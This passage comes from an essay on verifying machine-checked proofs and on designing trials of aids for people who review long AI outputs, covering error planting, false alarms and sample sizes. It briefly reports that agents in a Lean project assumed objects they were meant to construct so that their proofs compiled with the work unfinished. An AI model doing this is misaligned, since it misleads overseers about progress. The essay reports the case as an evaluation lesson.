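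A reader can look for this kind of fault by trying a definition on something that should fail it. If a distribution of particles that breaks the laws of motion still counts as a solution, the definition is wrong. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The team added such checks after a theorem with contradictory assumptions passed a different check, in which the formal statement was translated back into ordinary language and compared with the original. The automatic test would not have caught the zero function, because the assumptions there were consistent and the fault was in a definition.

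AI reviewers can repeatedly miss false statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory in which three such statements survived several rounds of AI checking. The paper reports that the agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites of the code, until a person constructed counterexamples. An agent's repeated failure to prove a statement is therefore a reason to suspect the statement as well as the agent.

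Reading the statement and definitions takes much less time than reading the proof, but it still takes effort. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem in quantum computing. One of the mathematicians behind the original theorem compared the final statements with the published ones, and the team traced the definitions back to Lean's basic terms. The number of marked gaps in the code was a poor measure of progress. At one point there was only one, but 114 of the 283 statements the team was tracking were unfinished. Some agents had assumed the existence of objects they were supposed to construct, so their own proofs compiled but the missing work was left to someone else.

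The work also corrected the published proof, which lacked two conditions in its main theorem and contained several wrong error estimates. Formalisation can thus help people find mistakes in a written proof, since a step that an agent can't complete shows them where to look.

Definitions need more attention as formal libraries grow. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a library whose term "IsPrime" covers only primes greater than 3. Someone could then correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and a reader who assumes "IsPrime" has its usual meaning would wrongly conclude that this is also true of 2 and 3. Reviewing every definition once is not enough, because a later update may change one.

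A machine-checked proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem. A reader who took the Lean file as confirmation of the written argument would have been misled.

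Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it delivers, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. The Lean version is weaker, so Lean has not checked the estimate in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written estimate is wrong, and the formal proof doesn't depend on it. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate elsewhere still has to check it by hand.

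## How should an aid be tested?

A trial can show which aids would help a mathematician find more mistakes, which the records of First Proof's referees can't. But the same aid may look useful or useless depending on which errors the outputs contain, what the researchers measure, who takes part, and what the group without the aid gets instead.

### What published evaluations report

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined how researchers use human raters to evaluate long model-written texts. They read 284 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and its sister conferences. They checked each paper for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation, and counted even brief mentions.

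| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that the raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about half |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals | 9% |
| A calculation of how many judgements the study needed | none |

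Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of the 20 details, but more than half reported 7 or fewer. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were 3 raters and 170 outputs. These papers evaluated models rather than aids for raters, but a trial of an aid needs the same details. Researchers also increasingly use human ratings to check whether a model can replace human raters, so a weak human evaluation can make an unreliable automatic judge look reliable.

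### Planted or natural errors

Natural errors ultimately matter most, but they may be too rare to measure how often reviewers catch them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an aid on real court files averaging about 55 pages. In these cases, a company sued over a debt and asked the court to rule without a response from the defendant. Sixty-six law students checked the files against seven legal requirements. Some also saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with quotations from the file.

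Students with the AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 26% faster. This is encouraging evidence for aids that help people search long documents, though people, not models, had presumably prepared most of the files. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For example, unaided students who rejected a case because of the date of the last payment were right 41% of the time, compared with 57% for aided students. The trial provides much less evidence about whether the AI helps people catch serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to block the judgment. Judging by the published rates, unaided students caught 8 of these and aided students caught 9.

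Planting errors solves this problem, but the experimenters then decide how hard the errors are to find. An aid may also do well because its designers and the people who planted the errors had the same kinds of mistake in mind. Using errors from an independent source is a partial remedy. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a collection of correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems. For most of the flawed solutions, experts have noted where the error is or what is wrong.

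| Dataset | Source of the errors | Samples with reliable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | GPT-4 drafted wrong solutions and experts revised most of them | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and related subjects) | GPT-4 planted errors and the researchers checked them | 190 |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 planted bugs and tests confirmed them | 1,266 |
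| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both right and wrong answers | 372 |

Good labels take a lot of work. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the clinicians who judged the medical answers spent a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so the researchers marked those questions as unreliable.

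The collection suits tests of critiques or debates on subjects that raters don't know well. It is less suitable for testing whether an aid helps people review long outputs, because the solutions in CELS average only 10 to 13 sentences. To test that, researchers could take long reports that experts have checked and plant several kinds of error in them, including delocalised ones like the conflicting fleet sizes in the bus report. They should report the detection rate for each kind, since an aid that catches arithmetic errors may still miss contradictions.

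### What to count

A trial should also include outputs without serious errors, because reviewers can find more errors just by objecting more often. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read breast X-rays with and without software that marks suspicious areas. With the software, they flagged 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but also 24% of the healthy cases instead of 17%.

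Model reviewers show the same trade-off. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes to scientific code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes. Without the harmless changes, the test would have ranked those three first.

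Researchers should also record why a rater rejects an output. Someone who rejects the bus report only because of a misspelt street name gives the right verdict but misses the error in the fleet size. In one FindTheFlaws test, programmers judged whether arguments about a piece of code were sound. Their verdicts scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but they named the same problem as the reference label in only 60% of the flawed arguments. When an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, they named the problem only 26% of the time. The true percentages may be somewhat higher, because a model compared the descriptions, and experts can describe the same fault in different ways.

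Agreement and satisfaction are poor substitutes for these counts. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Mei and colleagues point out that low agreement is hard to interpret because it can come from unclear instructions or from real differences of opinion. On satisfaction, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu.

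### Who takes part, and what they expect

An aid can help people more if they miss more. *Performing rapid reviews* reports that when one person selected studies for a medical review, experienced reviewers missed 3% of the relevant studies and less experienced ones missed 6%. An aid that prevented half of these misses would save twice as many studies for the less experienced group. An employer should therefore test an aid on the kind of people who will use it. McAleese and colleagues make a similar point about their contractors, who represented the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, though not the best possible human performance.

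One session is rarely enough to test an aid, because its benefit can disappear as raters gain practice, and people may become careless once they trust it. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Elangovan and colleagues write that a tool's appearance influences people most when they first use it. A trial lasting several weeks can detect such changes, provided the unaided group works over the same period. Jain and colleagues reran their unaided group alongside the aided ones for this reason.

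If the aid gives verdicts, the trial must include some wrong ones to measure over-reliance. Researchers can quickly produce plenty of wrong advice by telling an assistant to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. However, a model that argues for an answer on instruction may be more or less convincing than one that has made a real mistake, and raters who know that half the advice is wrong will be unusually suspicious.

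*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used real mistakes instead. The researchers chose difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 had answered correctly, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Reading arguments for both answers made participants more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The researchers also recommend comparing the accuracy of aided people with the accuracy of always accepting the model's answer, which would be 75% on these questions.

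This comparison can change how we interpret a success. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model did better than people working alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a simple strategy might explain part of this gain, with people answering the questions they knew and following the model on the rest. People who use this strategy will lose their advantage over the model alone as models come to know everything that they know.

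What raters are told about the error rate can also affect how they review. One of the clinicians in FindTheFlaws agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149 medical questions. After learning that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of the set correctly, the clinician agreed with it on 58% of the rest. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a model that reviewed another model's drafts. When 30% of the drafts were wrong but the reviewer was told 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, it looked something up in every review, and none of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

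People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. A trial where half the reports are flawed may therefore overestimate how many errors the same raters would catch in ordinary work. Mixing a few planted errors into weeks of mostly sound work is more realistic, though it takes raters many more hours to encounter the same number of errors.

### How many raters does a trial need?

Suppose raters find 60% of errors without an aid and 70% with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called 80% power. The number of judgements needed in each group is then

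(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. A judgement here means one rater's chance to find one error.

This formula assumes that judgements are independent, but a careful rater will do better than average on most errors. The intraclass correlation measures how much one rater's judgements resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If it is 0.1 and each rater faces 10 errors, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 671 judgements, or 68 raters. Giving each rater 30 errors instead reduces the number of raters only to 46, and no number of errors per rater reduces it below 36.

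Many published trials are much smaller. Akinola and Osofisan had 10 students per group, the experiment on splitting a code change had 14 reviewers per group, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues had 15 to 29 developers per group. Fregnan and colleagues had 50 and 56 people, but each comparison concerned a single defect. The ten groups in the main comparison by Jain and colleagues averaged 72 people, who each judged many sentences. For *Confirmation bias*, the researchers calculated in advance that they needed 192 participants to have a good chance of detecting a small effect.

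With 14 raters per group and three errors each, a trial would detect the rise from 60% to 70% only about one time in seven. A difference would have to be at least 22 points to count as significant, more than twice the real effect. So a significant benefit found in a trial this small is probably an overestimate, and a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence about whether the aid works.

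Researchers need fewer people if each rater works both with and without the aid, on different outputs, because differences between raters then largely cancel out. In the example, about 32 people in total would be enough instead of 136, if the aid helps everyone equally and each person faces 10 errors in each condition. Half of them should start with the aid and half without it. The drawback is that people may learn something from the aid that they still use when it is gone.

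Adding more raters to a trial can't make up for having too few different errors. If 70 people look for the same ten errors, the result is precise only for those ten, so it is better to give people different outputs. A trial that relies on natural errors can need a very large number of outputs. When Worledge and colleagues audited 188 court cases, 4% had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. At that rate, each group in a trial would have to review about 8,800 cases to encounter 353 such defects.

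The number of participants a trial needs also depends on how they give their answers. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans*, estimated that comparing four models takes 32 participants if they score each text directly, but 299 if they compare texts in pairs. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only five people per method, but a small pilot can help researchers choose a method before running the full trial.

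### What else could the time buy?

Suppose the aid that raises detection from 60% to 70% also lengthens the review from 20 minutes to 30. An employer could use the extra time differently, such as by paying a second rater to review the same output. If two unaided raters' misses are independent, both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they find 84%.

In practice, raters' misses are seldom independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each rater finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. One rater finds 60% of all errors on average. Two raters together find 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, which makes 75% overall.

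| Arrangement | Errors found | Total work |
|---|---|---|
| One rater without the aid | 60% | 20 minutes |
| One rater with the aid | 70% | 30 minutes |
| Two raters without the aid, independent misses | 84% | 40 minutes |
| Two raters without the aid, easy and hard errors | 75% | 40 minutes |

If the raters' misses are independent, the second rater adds 1.2 percentage points per minute and the aid adds 1.0. If some errors are easy to find and others are hard, the second rater adds only 0.75, so the aid is the better use of time. An employer therefore can't tell which is better from one rater's detection rate, and has to measure how many errors two raters find together.

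*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports on 99,013 breast cancer screenings that two radiologists had read separately. The first radiologist caught 616 of 866 cancers, or 71%. The second caught 82 of the remaining 250, but would have caught about 178 if they had been equally good and the two radiologists' misses had been independent. The real overlap in misses may be smaller than this suggests, because 162 cancers came to light only between screening rounds, and some of those probably weren't visible yet at screening. The second radiologist also raised 530 additional false alarms, more than six for each additional cancer.

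In other tasks, misses seem to overlap less. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which one person found 86.6% of the relevant studies for a medical review and two people found 97.5%. If their misses had been independent, two people would have found 98.2%. Perhaps most of these misses were momentary slips, which differ from person to person, whereas a faint tumour is hard for any radiologist to see. Delocalised defects in a long report are probably also hard for any reviewer to see. Two raters who use the same checklist or read the same AI critique may also overlook the same things.

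The other alternative is to give the unaided rater the same 30 minutes. If that raises detection from 60% to 68%, the aid itself contributes only two points. This is plausible, since Baum and colleagues found that the time developers spent mattered more than their working memory. Worledge and colleagues gave both groups an explicit list of requirements and up to ten minutes per case, while the court averaged about four. This made the comparison stricter than one with ordinary court practice. However, when time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slower student could be counted as missing a defect they never reached.

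Researchers should record how long both groups actually take, as *Counting the Bandages* recommends. They should interpret these times together with the number of missed errors, because a reviewer who trusts an assistant too much finishes faster and misses more errors.

A trial cannot show whether an aid can replace a second reader if it leaves the second reader out. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) examined whether software could replace one of the two radiologists in breast screening. Nine large studies could not answer this because they compared a radiologist using the software only with a radiologist working alone. Only four studies qualified for the review, three of them of low quality, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

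A later Swedish trial, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, made the right comparison by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading. It reduced reading work by 44% and did not significantly increase false alarms.

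A trial for long AI outputs could be much smaller but should include the same kind of comparison. For the aid in the example, researchers could assign the same reports to single unaided raters with 20 minutes, single unaided raters with 30 minutes, single aided raters with 30 minutes, and pairs of unaided raters with 20 minutes each. If the aided raters find no more errors than the unaided raters who had 30 minutes, the employer should pay for the extra time instead of the aid. If the pairs find more errors than the aided raters, the employer has to decide whether finding them is worth another ten minutes of work and any additional false alarms.
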